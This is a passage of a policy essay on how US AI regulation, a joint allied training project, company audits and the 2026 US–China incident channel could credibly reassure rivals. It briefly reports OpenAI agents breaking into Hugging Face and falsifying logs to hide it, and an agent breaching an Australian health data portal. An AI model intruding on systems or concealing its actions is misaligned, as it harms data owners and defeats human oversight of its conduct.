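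To be a credible signal, regulation also has to last. In September 2024, Belfield could describe frontier regulation as American government policy, but it rested largely on the Biden executive order that Trump later revoked. A statute would be harder to undo, because Congress would have to vote to repeal it.

A law binding American companies would give Washington control it lacks. Beijing already has great power over its companies, but foreigners mostly can't see how it uses that power, so another Chinese law would reassure them only if they could check its enforcement.

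### A joint public–private project

Belfield goes further, proposing that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together. He argues that such a project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful, and less adversarial, than one run by large technology companies or a single state. Its members would also share the cost. He estimated that a training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, beyond the reach of almost any company. The cost argument has since weakened, because by late 2025 Stargate's private backers were planning to spend on that scale.

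A joint project has advantages as a signal. The government could make promises about models it helped to run, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. Allies could leave if Washington broke its word, a much harsher penalty than embarrassment.

The project could nevertheless alarm a rival more than competing companies would. The premises for this argument come from Patell and Guest, who do not apply them to Belfield's proposal. In their account, a rival is tempted to attack if it believes that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it. A project that pooled the chips and staff of the leading laboratories might make the advantage more likely, and it would remove companies' ability to refuse. The rival's expected loss from waiting is the chance of the advantage, times the chance of abuse, times the harm. If the project doubled the chance of the advantage,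 it would have to halve the chance of abuse to keep the expected loss from rising.

Belfield's order of steps makes a credible signal harder to send. He would begin with a pilot among partners, then increase investment, bring in the remaining projects, and only then reach agreements with adversaries. China would watch the most capable American laboratories combine before it received any assurance. His proposed limits on chip imports by countries that refuse international safeguards would add to its suspicion. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

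The project would therefore probably alarm a rival more than reassure it, unless the rival gained something early, such as inspections during the pilot. Belfield's case is stronger if the realistic alternative is an American government project without allies, because such a project would frighten a rival just as much and put fewer checks on Washington.

### Companies that verify themselves

Companies could instead reassure foreigners directly by letting outsiders check their work. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, explains how in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He calls a developer benign if outsiders can be highly confident that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, will not let others steal or misuse its technology to cause one, and does not plan deliberate harm. The developer's statements about risks and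 uses must also be complete and accurate.

The main difficulty is that the necessary evidence may include trade or military secrets. Brundage suggests neutral auditors who could confirm a claim without publishing everything behind it. Companies could also share information step by step, each revealing more as others did. He would pay people who exposed false claims, for example by reporting a secret data centre or a laboratory that showed auditors a different model from the one it used. He also wants high-profile trials modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

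An audit is better than a company's promise because it can give a rival direct evidence. Companies can change their promises quickly, as Anthropic did in 2026. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's revised safety policy committed it only to matching competitors' safety efforts, and that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. An outside auditor could report such a change but could not prevent it.

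The auditor has to be someone the rival trusts. The White House Accord lets each American company choose its own, which would probably not satisfy Yuyuantantian, which had demanded common audit rules. An evaluator approved by both governments would do better, but neither has offered the other access to its leading laboratories. Brundage himself says company audits are not enough. He wants governments to track computing power, because otherwise a large organisation will remain under suspicion even after showing that some of its projects are benign.

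A company can also prove things only about itself. An audit could show Beijing that Anthropic's safeguards worked, but not what the Pentagon would do with another company's model. Audits and laws are therefore both needed, because laws can stop companies from avoiding the auditors, and auditors can show foreign governments that companies are following the law.

### The incident channel

The US–China agreement of September 2026 is an early test of whether governments can make useful commitments about systems they do not run. At earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, the Los Angeles Times reports. That November the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but governments operate those weapons themselves.

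After the summit in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI instead of AI (*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The Chinese text did not use the term. The difference is probably political, but the officials who run the channel would need one definition of an incident.

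The US and Chinese governments could warn each other about an AI incident only if they knew about it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first need a system that made its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two could then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Arab 48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, noted that the White House document did not name the agencies that would run the channel or the incidents that would require its use. Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

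Triolo's point supports the case for binding law. If companies don't have to report to their own government, it can't reliably warn another. Its silence during a crisis could mean nothing happened, the company hadn't told it, or the government was hiding something. Even a legal duty to report wouldn't solve the problem completely, because companies may not know what their own AI systems have done. According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

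The announcement was a weak signal because neither government gave up anything to make it. Patell and Guest argue that diplomacy can still help because regular contact lets officials negotiate stronger commitments and notice changing aims. Using the channel would reveal more than creating it. A government that reported its own company's accident before the rival discovered it would accept embarrassment and perhaps demands for compensation. A government that wanted to hide its companies' activities would be much less willing to report it.

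China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place before the summit as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade talks gives both sides a regular meeting but makes it easier to mix safety with disputes over chips. In November, Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two countries were establishing. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The White House had said the next exchange would occur by November, but in early December it was still unclear whether it had happened or whether the channel worked.

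At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition is compatible with an agreement to report accidents, but it makes a common reporting requirement for companies less likely. If Washington leaves reporting voluntary, Beijing has to judge each company's honesty as well as the government's.

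### The Australian portal

In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia treated the breach as the company's act, not as an intrusion by the US government. The breach therefore carried almost no weight as evidence of US intentions, even though the target belonged to a foreign government.

Australia is a close American ally with many other sources of information about Washington's intentions. China would have fewer reasons to be patient. But the case shows how the separation between companies and the state can protect relations between governments. OpenAI had to answer for its agent, and Washington did not have to persuade Canberra that it had not ordered the agent's actions.

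Each proposal for making state signals more credible would change this. Under a licensing law, Australia could have asked why American regulators had approved the agent. With outside verification, it could have asked the auditors what they knew, though the company would probably still have taken most of the blame. If a joint project had built the agent, the breach would have been much closer to an act of the American state. If Australia had been a partner in that project, it would have shared responsibility for the breach of its own portal.
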